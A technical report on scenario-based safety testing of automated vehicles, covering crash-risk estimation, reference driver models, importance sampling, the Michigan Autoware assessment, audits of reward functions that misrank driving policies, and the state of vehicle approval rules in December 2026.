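The operational design domain determines which scenarios matter. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system for American city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and sunny or cloudy weather. The results don't show how the system would drive on a motorway or in snow.

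Scenarios come from recordings of ordinary driving, from crash records and from expert analysis. Recordings capture common situations, crash records add events too rare to turn up in a few weeks of driving, and experts can add combinations of conditions that neither source contains. Only the recordings show how often a scenario occurs, called its exposure.

In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023), De Gelder and Op den Camp of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, extracted scenarios from 63 hours of driving. Their program tags what each nearby vehicle is doing, such as changing lane or driving ahead of the recording car, and searches for combinations of tags. It counts a cut-in when a vehicle that is changing lane becomes the leading vehicle, and it found 297 of these, or 4.71 per hour.

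A scenario then passes through the four levels of detail set out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025). The ranges below come from the TNO study, and the single test case is the author's.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional: plain words | A car from the next lane moves in front of the tested car |
| Abstract: machine-readable | The same event, with formal roles for the two cars and the lanes |
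| Logical: parameter ranges | Gap of 0.9 to 120 m, tested car at up to 50 m/s, other car at 0.1 to 2 times that speed |
| Concrete: one test case | Gap of 12 m, tested car at 25 m/s, other car at 20 m/s |

To set the ranges, someone has to decide how rare a case must be before testers may ignore it. De Gelder and Op den Camp choose each range so that

exposure × share of cases outside the range = threshold

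They recorded a leading vehicle slowing down 20.6 times per hour. If testers may ignore cases that occur less than once in 10 hours, the tests have to cover 99.5% of these events, which means braking of up to 3.0 m/s². With a threshold of once in 100 hours, the limit rose to 5.4 m/s². Another method, which fits a curve to the hardest 10% of braking events, gave a limit of only 3.4 m/s² for the same threshold. The two figures differ partly because the first method also had to bound the vehicles' speeds. However, 63 hours of data can't reliably show what happens once in 100 hours. The researchers recommend recording for about as many hours as the threshold specifies, so a threshold of once in 5,000 hours would take roughly 5,000 hours of recordings.

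Describing a scenario by a few numbers also loses information. In a second study, *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) simulated recorded motorway scenarios twice, once with the full recorded movements and once with a simplified description. When a leading car braked, simulations based on its starting speed, final speed and average deceleration missed many failures that occurred with the full recording. An auditor should therefore replay some complete recordings alongside the simplified cases.

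The choice of cases depends on what testers want to know. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system can handle cut-ins at all. It calculates the least braking that would avoid a collision and compares it with how hard people brake in recorded cut-ins. It discards cases that need almost no reaction and cases where no driver could avoid a collision, and samples most densely among the hard cases in between. Like adversarial search, this is a good way to find weaknesses, but the share of failures is not a crash rate. To estimate a crash rate, testers need to sample cases in proportion to how often they occur in traffic, or correct the results for the difference.

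Most runs take place in simulation, which is fast and puts nobody at risk. Track and road tests are used to check whether the simulation is accurate. Waymo (2022) describes using all three before it first removed human drivers from its cars, and again for new software releases.

### ISO 34502, StreetWise and SUNRISE

ISO 34502, an international standard published in 2022, sets out a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise when every part works but the system isn't good enough at its task. Liu and colleagues object that such standards cover the vehicle's own functions, such as perception, but not enough of its behaviour among other road users.

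Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) explain in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* that a scenario database, such as TNO's StreetWise, can supply exposure (how often each scenario occurs in driving) as well as test cases when its scenarios come from a continuous stream of driving data. Even a large collection can't supply exposure if it contains only crashes or difficult cases.

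No single organisation has recorded every kind of road and weather, so the EU project SUNRISE developed a federation layer, a common interface for searching several databases with different formats. A later project, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the selected scenarios cover an operational design domain, and a record of each search so that others can reconstruct it. Searching several databases gives a tester more scenarios, but the databases' exposure figures can't simply be averaged, because cut-ins per hour on a German motorway don't predict cut-ins per hour in a Spanish town.

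Scenario-based tests fit into a test method that a United Nations working group is developing. The method combines simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release.

### The risk formula

Op den Camp and de Gelder estimate risk by combining three quantities for each scenario and adding up the results:

risk = Σ exposure × probability of collision × severity

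Exposure is how many times per hour the scenario occurs. The probability of collision is the share of those encounters in which the policy crashes, and severity is the average harm per collision.

The 2023 TNO study contains enough data for an example. Its policy is a simple model of a human driver who keeps a gap of 1.2 seconds, reacts after 0.92 seconds on average and brakes at no more than 6 m/s². The exposures and collision probabilities are from the study, but the severity values, which are the chances that a collision injures someone, are assumptions.

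| Scenario | Exposure per hour | Probability of collision | Assumed chance of injury | Injury crashes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading vehicle brakes | 20.6 | 0.00078 | 10% | 0.0016 |
| Another car cuts in | 4.71 | 0.0021 | 5% | 0.0005 |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 4.63 | 0.0000026 | 30% | 0.000004 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.0021** |

The policy would injure someone about once every 480 hours of driving. At the average speed of the drivers in the study, who covered 6,000 km in 63 hours, that is one injury crash every 45,000 km. A cut-in is more than twice as likely to end in a collision as braking by the vehicle ahead, but braking causes three quarters of the injuries because it is so common.

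The same data also show that something is wrong with the simulation. Without the severity column, the policy collides once every 3,700 km in these three scenarios alone. Liu and colleagues put the human crash rate in Michigan at 3 per million miles, or one crash every 536,000 km. Differences in road type are unlikely to explain a factor of 145. The simulated driver never steers to avoid a collision, and the smoothed distributions may produce combinations of speed and gap that real drivers avoid. De Gelder and Op den Camp present the study as a proof of concept and accept that the simulations need further evidence. An auditor can check any risk estimate this way by calculating an ordinary human driver's risk with the same tools and comparing it with crash records.

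### When the policy changes its own exposure

The formula uses the same exposure for every policy, which isn't quite right. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that data from human drivers may not reflect what automated vehicles encounter, and *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) makes the same objection to TNO's approach.

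Suppose one policy leaves such a long gap that other cars cut in twice as often, but each cut-in is half as likely to end in a collision. Its overall risk from cut-ins is unchanged. A tester who used the original cut-in rate would conclude that the risk had halved, and might rank the policy above one that is safer.

Scenario-based tests can also overstate a policy's crash risk. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) distinguishes between avoiding a conflict and avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun. A test that starts with a pedestrian already in the road leaves out any crashes a policy would have prevented by slowing down earlier. The best remedy is to count how often each policy gets into each scenario on complete simulated trips.

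Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, rank vehicles by the share of all possible scenarios that is risky for them, without weighting scenarios by how often they occur (exposure). Their analysis suggests that for very safe vehicles this gives nearly the same ranking as crash rates. That may hold when failures are spread out in similar ways, but a policy that fails in 1% of the scenario space would rank as safer than one that fails in 2%, even if the 1% occurs every day and the 2% almost never does. The method is useful where exposure data are missing, but an auditor shouldn't rely on it alone to prove misranking.

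### Pass criteria

A tester can work backwards from an agreed level of risk. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) sets a tolerable rate for each level of severity and requires that no functional scenario exceed it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calculates the highest acceptable probability of the hazardous behaviour by dividing an allowed injury rate by the product of the scenario's rate and the probabilities of collision and injury.

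In the example above, suppose the approving body wants no more than one injury crash per 500,000 km and allots a third of that to cut-ins. At 4.71 cut-ins per hour and a 5% chance of injury per collision, the policy may collide in no more than 0.027% of cut-ins, or about one in 3,700. The simulated human driver fails because it collides nearly eight times as often as this limit allows.

The total permitted risk has to be fixed before anyone divides it among functional scenarios. If every scenario gets its own full allowance, splitting cut-ins into those from the left and those from the right doubles the permitted risk from cut-ins without any change to the vehicle.

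### Comparing the policy with a careful human driver

Regulators often use a different criterion. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires that the system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Testers decide what is preventable by simulating a skilled, attentive human driver in the same scenario. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the automated system must avoid it too.

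The result depends on which model represents that driver. In their 2024 study, de Gelder and Op den Camp tested four published driver models in the same scenarios from German motorways, which they made harder by shortening the initial gap to as little as 0.2 seconds. The table gives the number of collisions.

| Driver model | How it reacts | Cut-in, 3,620 runs | Car ahead leaves the lane, 8,190 runs | Car ahead brakes, 4,820 runs |
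|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reg157 | Brakes 0.35 s after time to collision falls below a limit | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Careful and competent driver | Brakes 0.6 s after time to collision falls below 2 s | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | Brakes early and gently | 387 | 23 | 15 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Brakes when safe distances are violated | 266 | 21 | 6 |

A policy that crashed in 1,000 of the 4,820 braking scenarios would have fewer collisions than the "careful and competent" driver but 167 times as many as the model in the last row. The first two models do badly because they ignore the leading car's deceleration and start braking too late. The models can't all accurately represent a good human driver, and the study doesn't establish which comes closest, since nobody drove these shortened versions of the scenarios.

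In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a more elaborate model called ReD, short for Reference Driver. Its predecessor, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver with their eyes on the conflict, and mainly predicts when that driver would react. ReD also simulates whether the driver brakes, swerves or does both, and can simulate the driver slowing down before a conflict begins. It is based on research with TU Delft, and other researchers can use the code under a non-commercial licence.

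*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the preprint of that research, compares the model with human behaviour in three scenarios. The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to reproduce what people did in two of them, so agreement in those two is weak evidence that it would predict people's reactions elsewhere. Waymo also uses the model to judge its own vehicles. Publishing the code lets a regulator commission an independent comparison of the model with human drivers before adopting it.

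Testers also have to choose between comparing averages and comparing individual cases. A policy that only needs a lower collision rate than the human model across all cut-ins may still crash in some that a person would easily avoid. Requiring it to avoid every collision that the human model avoids is closer to what people expect, but could keep off the road a vehicle that would prevent more crashes than it caused. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest that the two criteria can be combined. The average is the relevant figure for ranking two policies, and the individual cases help to explain it.

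### How many runs are enough

If a policy crashes with probability p in each run, it gets through n independent runs without a crash with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that the result leaves plausible:

p ≈ 3/n

A thousand runs without a collision show, with 95% confidence, that the policy crashes in fewer than 0.3% of such encounters. To meet the limit for cut-ins in the example above, it would need about 11,000 runs without a collision. For this bound to hold, the cases have to be random draws from the traffic the vehicle will meet. Running the same case a thousand times in a simulator that always gives the same result counts as one run.

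Ranking two policies can take even more runs than measuring the crash risk of one. If one policy crashes in 10 of 10,000 runs and the other in 20, the difference is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Running both policies on the same cases helps, because neither can then get easier traffic by chance.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. Testers choose dangerous cases more often than they occur, then give each result a weight to correct for it:

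weight = natural probability of the case / probability of choosing it

Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is very tight, and the policy crashes in 10% of those and in no others. Ten thousand ordinary runs would include about ten tight cut-ins and one crash. If the tester instead makes half of the 10,000 runs tight cut-ins, there will be about 500 crashes, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is then 500 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true crash probability, and chance affects this estimate far less than one from ordinary runs.

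In the TNO study, 10,000 ordinary simulations of a cut-in produced 24 collisions. Importance sampling gave a similar collision probability with a standard error less than a seventh as large. By the author's calculation, ordinary sampling would need about half a million runs to match that precision. In the scenario with a slower vehicle ahead, 10,000 ordinary runs produced no collisions, which shows only that the probability is below 0.0003. Importance sampling gave an estimate of 0.0000026 with a standard error of 0.0000021, so even this estimate is very rough.

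The method only helps if testers know roughly where the danger is. They usually choose cases that would be hard for a human driver or a simple model, but a learned policy may fail in cases that look easy. If testers rarely choose those cases, the estimated crash risk can be too low and still appear precise.

Scenarios that nobody has listed are harder to assess. By the same 95% rule, unlisted events could occur as often as once every 21 hours even if 63 hours of recordings contain none. A target of one injury crash per 500,000 km allows only about one such crash every 5,000 hours. An unlisted scenario could therefore cause as many injury crashes as the target allows without appearing in the data.

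### The October 2026 assessment

Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan combined a test of known scenarios with a search for unknown ones. They applied both to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source Autoware software, in a simulation of Mcity, the university's test track.

The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test. It covers 14 skills, each with between 33 and 99 cases, and runs every case three times. One collision in any run means that the system lacks the skill. Autoware passed 6 of the 14, including cut-ins, following another car, pedestrians at a crosswalk and traffic lights. It failed these eight:

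| Skill | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle entering its lane | 71% |
| Vehicle turning left across its path | 56% |
| Vehicle merging into the roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 7% |
| Vehicle turning right | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 3% |

The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so these are not crash rates for ordinary driving. Passing is also less conclusive than it sounds. They designed the cut-in test for 95% confidence, but it has only 36 cases. If these were random draws, a system that passed all 36 could still plausibly have a failure rate of up to 8%. The stronger claim depends on assuming that a system that passes one case will also pass similar ones.

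The Driving Intelligence Test gave a reason to doubt that assumption. In this test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a route with junctions and roundabouts, among simulated drivers who sometimes failed to notice another vehicle. At each critical moment, the program picked the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and made its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. It then used importance sampling to correct the result. In one small roundabout, Autoware changed its path to avoid a merging car and got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular relative position, so a test with slightly different positions would have missed it. The developers have since fixed the bug.

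Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, or one crash every 535 km. That is about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. In some crashes, Autoware had right of way and did not react to an aggressive driver until the other car was in its path. Counting these crashes is reasonable for a safety ranking, since a more careful driver would have avoided some of them.

The crash rate doesn't capture every fault. Autoware also stopped at a green light because it expected another car to run a red light. It blocked the junction but hit nothing, so the share of trips completed has to be reported alongside the crash rate here too.

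Tests on the real track were much smaller. A Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten cases, five with a dummy car turning left and five with a dummy child crossing the road. Even if the cases had been random, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above 26%. The Tesla tests do show that an outside laboratory can test a commercial car without the manufacturer's help. In a second test, the researchers drove a real Lincoln running Autoware on an empty track, fed it simulated traffic, and saw a similar variety of crashes.

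### The 2025 critique and the answers to it

Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing lacks a statistical foundation. They say that testers have no principled rule for when to stop, and that covering 100% of the scenarios on a list doesn't show how much risk remains. The percentage also depends on an arbitrary choice of interval size. Twelve tests can cover every 10 m interval of gaps up to 120 m, but only a tenth of the 1 m intervals.

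They also question whether hard scenarios are the best way to make a vehicle safer. A study of IBM software found that more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Finding and fixing many such faults barely changes the risk.

Scenario-based tests find a fault sooner than random driving when the affected scenario is rare, but later when it is common. In a hypothetical example, testers have 10,000 runs and 100 types of scenario, and the policy fails in 1% of cases of one type. Giving each type 100 runs has a 63% chance of finding the fault. If that type makes up 0.01% of traffic, random driving includes only about one such case and has a 1% chance of finding the fault. If the type makes up 20% of traffic, random driving includes about 2,000 cases and is almost certain to find it.

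The critique is convincing against coverage percentages, but much less so against tests that account for exposure. Zhao and colleagues themselves show how to calculate the remaining risk by multiplying the failure probability in each type of scenario by how often that type occurs, then summing the results. This is the risk formula without severity. TNO's work follows the same principle, and the Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate for complete trips. Testers can also use such an estimate to decide when to stop, continuing until its upper bound falls below the agreed limit.

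Some problems remain despite these answers. Exposure figures go out of date as new roads and roadworks change traffic. A software update can change the failure probability, in which case the old version's results no longer apply directly to the new one. Nearly all of the runs also take place in a simulator.

### Checking the simulator

Zhao and colleagues propose testing a simulator by comparing its failure rate with the rate on the road. In their invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points. They get only 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulations raises confidence to 91%. The simulator passes only after the testers improve it and its near-miss rate rises to 2.9%.

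This works for near misses because they are common. A small road sample will usually contain no collisions, so a simulator that also produces none will appear to agree perfectly. After 500 road scenarios without a collision, the collision probability could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%, 22 times the limit for cut-ins calculated above. The two rates can also match when the failures differ, for example if the real car fails to detect cyclists and the simulated one misjudges lorries.

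The Michigan researchers' simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 times for real drivers in crash records. The researchers had adjusted how often the simulated drivers make each kind of mistake until the crashes resembled the real ones, so the close match shows that the adjustment worked, but not that people would behave the same way around an automated car.

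Autoware also received the exact positions of all other road users, both in simulation and on the track, so the crash rate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect them. The rate can still be used to compare two driving policies that will use the same sensors and perception software, as long as neither copes better with perception errors, but it shouldn't be used to estimate the finished vehicle's risk.

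Op den Camp and de Gelder want evidence of validation for every tool that contributes to a result, including the scenario database, the sampling method, the track equipment and the models of sensors, vehicles and people. This report suggests also testing a ranking by varying the simulator's uncertain settings, such as other drivers' reaction times and the grip of the road, within plausible limits. If the ranking changes, the simulator can't establish which policy is safer.

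### Developers who know the tests

A developer who knows the test cases can tune the policy to pass them, even when acting in good faith. Fixing each failure and rerunning the same cases will eventually produce a perfect result, but a policy that has passed 36 known cut-ins may still fail a new one.

Liu and colleagues reduce the problem by randomising the traffic on every lap. But the route stays the same, so a developer could still tune a policy to its roundabouts. It would be better to publish the operational design domain and the parameter ranges, but keep the concrete cases and some of the roads secret. The laboratory should draw new cases for each attempt.

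The laboratory should also count a developer's attempts. Suppose a policy is just bad enough that it has a 5% chance of passing the test, which means finishing without a collision. If the developer submits ten versions, none of them any better, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, even if the laboratory uses new cases every time. The laboratory therefore has to report failed attempts along with the successful one, and require more clean runs from a developer who has already failed.

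## Using scenario results to test the reward before approval

An auditor can compare the policies' crash rates in scenario-based tests with their expected returns and look for pairs in which the reward favours the more dangerous policy. The author developed the procedure below by combining existing methods, and it isn't an established standard.

1. Freeze the reward at the weights, discount factor and ending rules of the final training run.
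2. Collect five to ten policies, from cautious to assertive, and include some that a tester has deliberately made worse.
3. Run all of them through the same scenarios and the same complete trips.
4. For each policy, estimate the points it earns per kilometre before collision penalties, its crashes per kilometre and the share of trips it completes.
5. Rank the policies by expected return, then rank them again by crash risk.
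6. Examine every pair that the two rankings put in opposite orders.

Developers usually already have enough policies for this test, such as past releases, networks saved partway through training and versions trained with different reward weights. In self-play systems like Gigaflow, a tester can make one network drive more cautiously or more assertively by changing the reward weights it receives. The auditor still has to score every policy with the frozen reward.

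A tester can make a policy worse by delaying its braking by half a second, shortening the gap it keeps to the car ahead or letting it enter junctions earlier. The last two changes are better tests because they save time as well as adding risk. A policy that brakes late gains little extra reward, so almost any collision penalty is enough to rank it below the original.

The returns need the same exposure weights as the crash rates, because a policy's average reward over scenarios chosen to be hard is a poor estimate of its return on ordinary trips.

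A policy that never moves would rank first by crash risk, but people don't agree that it is better than a safe driver. So when the reward and crash risk rank two policies in opposite orders, that counts against the reward only if the safer policy also completes an agreed share of its trips.

### An example with four policies

In this invented example, policy A is assertive, B is moderate and C is cautious, while D is a copy of A that brakes late. All four complete nearly all their trips. The reward deducts 1 million points for a crash.

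| Policy | Points per km before collision penalties | Km per crash | Expected return per km | Rank by return | Rank by safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 59,000 | 983 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 980 | 200,000 | 975 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 950 | 588,000 | 948 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 1,000 | 20,000 | 950 | 3 | 4 |

The expected return is the points per kilometre minus the penalty divided by the kilometres per crash. For A, that is 1,000 − 1,000,000/59,000, or about 983.

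The reward ranks A first and C last, although A crashes ten times as often as C. Even the version that brakes late scores slightly higher than C. The reward orders only two of the six pairs correctly, A above D and B above D.

Over a million kilometres, A earns 50 million more points than C and has about 15 more crashes. The reward ranks C higher only if those extra crashes lose more than 50 million points in total. The penalty at which the two policies tie is the break-even collision penalty:

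break-even penalty = difference in points per km / difference in crashes per km

For A and C, this is 50 / (1/59,000 − 1/588,000), or about 3.3 million points. The same calculation for all four reversed pairs gives:

| Safer policy | Policy the reward prefers | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|
| C | D | 1.04 million |
| B | A | 1.7 million |
| C | A | 3.3 million |
| C | B | 9.1 million |

An auditor who had tested only A and C might have accepted a penalty of 4 million, which would correct three of the four pairs but leave B above C. Whether that is a misranking depends on the agreed standard. If the approving body wants at least 500,000 km per crash, it is a misranking, because C meets the target and B doesn't.

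If the safer of two policies also earns more points per kilometre before the penalty, it ranks higher at any penalty, even zero, so comparing the two is reassuring but doesn't test the size of the penalty.

A reward function that ranks moving policies correctly against each other may still misrank them against parking. With a reward of 1,000 points per kilometre and a crash penalty of 3.3 million points, any policy that averages more than 3,300 km between crashes still scores higher than parking.

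The example treats all crashes alike. If there are several kinds, the auditor multiplies each policy's rate for each kind of crash by the penalty for that kind, then subtracts the total from the policy's points per kilometre. No single penalty then marks the break-even point, but the auditor can calculate the factor by which all the penalties would have to rise for the two policies to score the same. This factor is the difference in points per kilometre, before crash penalties, divided by the difference in expected penalties per kilometre.

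It also ignores the points a car loses because a crash ends its trip. A car that crashes halfway through a 10 km trip loses about 5,000 points this way, which is small compared with a million-point crash penalty. Such losses matter a great deal in a reward like CaRL's, where the collision penalty is one point, so an auditor should compare the returns of whole trips for rewards of this kind.

Before raising the penalty, the auditor should break down each reversed pair by scenario, because a higher penalty isn't always the right repair. Suppose 40 of A's 50 extra points per kilometre and 12 of its 15 extra crashes come from junctions with blocked views. Comparing the returns of individual drives at those junctions, as in the diagnosis of a failed drive, may then reveal a fault in one term, such as a time penalty that is too high for a car waiting for a clear view.

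### When the crash rates are uncertain

Suppose the testers simulated 10 million km with each policy and counted 170 crashes for A and 17 for C. The difference is 153 crashes, with a 95% margin of error of about 27. If the points per kilometre are known exactly, the break-even penalty lies between about 2.8 and 4.0 million.

With a penalty of 1 million, policy A has a clearly higher expected return, and with 5 million, policy C does. With 3 million, the expected returns are too close to tell apart. In that case, the auditor can report that the reward barely distinguishes the two policies, which is itself a fault when one crashes ten times as often as the other.

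With a tenth of the driving, we would expect about 17 crashes for A and 2 for C. C would still be clearly safer, but the break-even penalty could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 million. We can therefore know which policy is safer without knowing which has the higher return.

If two policies crash 17 and 25 times in 10 million km, the results don't show which is safer, so the pair isn't evidence for or against the reward.

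Developers who compare policies by average return over a short test can miss the collision penalty. In 100,000 km, C has an 84% chance of not crashing and A has an 18% chance. If neither crashes, their average returns are 950 and 1,000. It is better to estimate the points and the crash rate separately, using importance sampling for the crashes, and then combine them.

Near misses are more common than crashes and could help to choose which pairs of policies need more driving. In October, the European Commission presented a test of two near-miss measures to a UN working group, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues documents on vehicle regulation, distance headway ranked a random crash as riskier than a random normal drive 88% of the time (an Area Under the Curve of 0.883), and time to collision did so 83% of the time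 (0.832). Recognising a crash is easier than ordering two careful policies, so near misses alone shouldn't decide whether the reward has reversed a pair.

### What approval requires in December 2026

| Where | Main rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that recognise each other's type approvals | UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted on 24 June 2026, in force no earlier than late December |
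| Countries that write UN rules into national law | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted on the same day, with national procedures to follow |
| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 |
| Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | In 2025, the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027 |
| United States | Self-certification, exemptions and crash reporting | Work on a federal performance standard began in March 2026 |
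| China | GB 44721:2026 | Applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028 |

The two UN rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that they have the same technical requirements but different legal effects. Under Regulation No. 185, one country approves a type of vehicle and other participating countries recognise the approval. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) also works for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation such as No. 185, so it can't be in force yet.

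Both rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, notes that the draft sets no single performance figure, so an approving body that wants to use 500,000 km per crash as its target won't find that number in the regulation.

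The official summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists what the GTR requires of manufacturers: a safety management system, validation by simulation, track tests and road tests, a safety case covering the whole driving task, and monitoring after release. The summary doesn't mention reward functions or training objectives. Neither does the list of the draft's contents in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator.

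The European regulation follows a similar plan. Its recitals, available on the legal database EUR-Lex, call for a safety management system, parameters for traffic scenarios, and criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and its simulation results. These cover the vehicle's behaviour and the evidence for it, but not training objectives. The regulation also compares the vehicle with a competently and carefully driven manual one, a standard that Op den Camp and de Gelder say still has to be quantified.

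Britain's Act uses a comparable standard, the safety of careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the detailed requirements to later rules. China's standard covers vehicles that drive themselves with or without a person ready to take over. The requirements that GlobalAutoRegs summarises also concern behaviour, namely how such a vehicle stops safely when something goes wrong.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards and need an exemption for those that don't. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes exemptions with operating conditions that the agency can change as the system develops. The agency is also preparing performance requirements for automated driving, which by law must be practicable and objective. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems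 between June and the end of 2025, but crash reports arrive too late for a check before release.

The UN and American rules are still developing. WP.29 may adopt a guidance document for its two regulations in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A new working group will first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with end-to-end systems on its agenda. The group's final proposals are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and verification.

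The UN process is unlikely to produce a direct rule about reward functions soon. The new group's mandate requires its proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral, and such a rule would apply only to systems that use reward functions. But the rules let manufacturers offer a reward check as evidence. Draft guidance on the competent and careful driver, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, allows different approaches without presuming that any is better.

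### Standards and guidance on AI in vehicles

When Britain and Germany proposed a WP.29 group on AI in 2025, they argued that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how developers build learned systems (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI*, 2025). A year later, the Swedish representative said WP.29 still needed to clarify how authorities should assess the use of AI.

The group has since drafted a reference document that lists risks at each stage of development. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives examples such as an improper definition of the intended use, opaque models, poisoned training data and insufficient test coverage. The examples don't include a reward that misranks policies, which could belong under specification or training. The April version of the group's catalogue contained 23 risks. Adding one called "training objective prefers unsafe behaviour" would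 be a modest change, and the group has until June 2027 to submit its formal document.

ISO/PAS 8800 is the main international specification on AI safety in road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it describes safety-related properties of AI systems that developers can use to support a safety claim. UL 4600, an American standard, provides methods for assessing the whole safety case. Developers could use a comparison of returns and crash rates as evidence under either document. Liu and colleagues criticise both for concentrating on the vehicle's own functions rather than on how it behaves among other road users. A reward check would only partly answer that criticism, because it depends on having good behavioural tests.

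Older standards are even less useful. Abouelazm and colleagues found that neither ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, nor the standard on the safety of the intended functionality defines safety in a way that a designer could turn into a reward. A developer can therefore follow both standards and still have no agreed ranking of policies to check the reward against.

Assurance methods for machine learning deal more directly with training. The University of York's AMLAS guidance describes how to build a safety argument in stages, from requirements through data and training to deployment. It was designed mainly for supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, and York researchers published an adaptation for reinforcement learning in 2025. In such an argument, a reward check fits naturally between the safety requirements and the training, since it tests whether the training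 objective agrees with the requirements.

### Where a reward check could enter

The easiest place for this test is the safety case, where a manufacturer could claim that its reward never ranks a policy with a clearly higher crash rate above one that meets the safety target. The manufacturer would support the claim with the written reward, the results for the agreed crash pairs, the table of policies and an explanation of every reversed pair. The claim covers only the policies in the table, so the approval authority should choose some of them, including degraded versions that the developer has not seen.

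Op den Camp and de Gelder distinguish requirements that a tester can check case by case, such as a minimum following distance, from general ones, such as causing no foreseeable and preventable collisions. General requirements need a convincing argument with quantified evidence. A reward check can contribute to that argument, but it can't replace test results for the vehicle.

They also describe how regulators can recommend such a check without making it compulsory, by publishing acceptable means of compliance. These are non-binding procedures that manufacturers may follow or replace with something equivalent. This approach would suit reward checks, because developers who don't use reinforcement learning could propose another method.

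An audit of the safety management system could examine how the company changes its reward function. The auditor would ask who is allowed to change a weight, who reviews the change, and whether the reviewer is independent of the team whose results depend on it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has proposed adding poor change management and a lack of independence between development and verification to the AI group's catalogue. Both proposals apply to reward functions, though neither mentions them.

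Software updates are the place where the check would matter most. A working paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats retraining as producing a new version, which needs renewed validation and assessment and a controlled update under UN Regulation No. 156. The author suggests different checks for different changes:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New reward weights or terms | Recalculate the returns of the stored policies, whose crash rates haven't changed |
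| Retraining with the same reward | Test the new policy and add it to the table |
| New roads, speeds or weather | Estimate the crash rates and points of all the policies again |

The first of these takes little work if the developer has kept complete logs, because it needs no new driving. The last takes a lot of work but is necessary, because a reward can rank policies correctly in one place and wrongly in another. If A and C both crashed twice as often in a busier city but still earned the same points, their break-even penalty would fall from 3.3 to 1.6 million. On quieter roads where both crashed half as often, it would rise to 6.6 million. A penalty of 4 million would therefore be large enough in the city but too small on the quieter roads.

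### Should approval examine the reward at all?

Approval applies to the vehicle, which doesn't contain the reward used to train its policy. One could argue that the reward no longer matters if the policy passes a sufficiently demanding test. Refusing to approve a safe vehicle because its reward was flawed would not protect anyone. CaRL's reward, for example, ranks a crash above parking, yet its policy had far fewer collisions than its predecessor.

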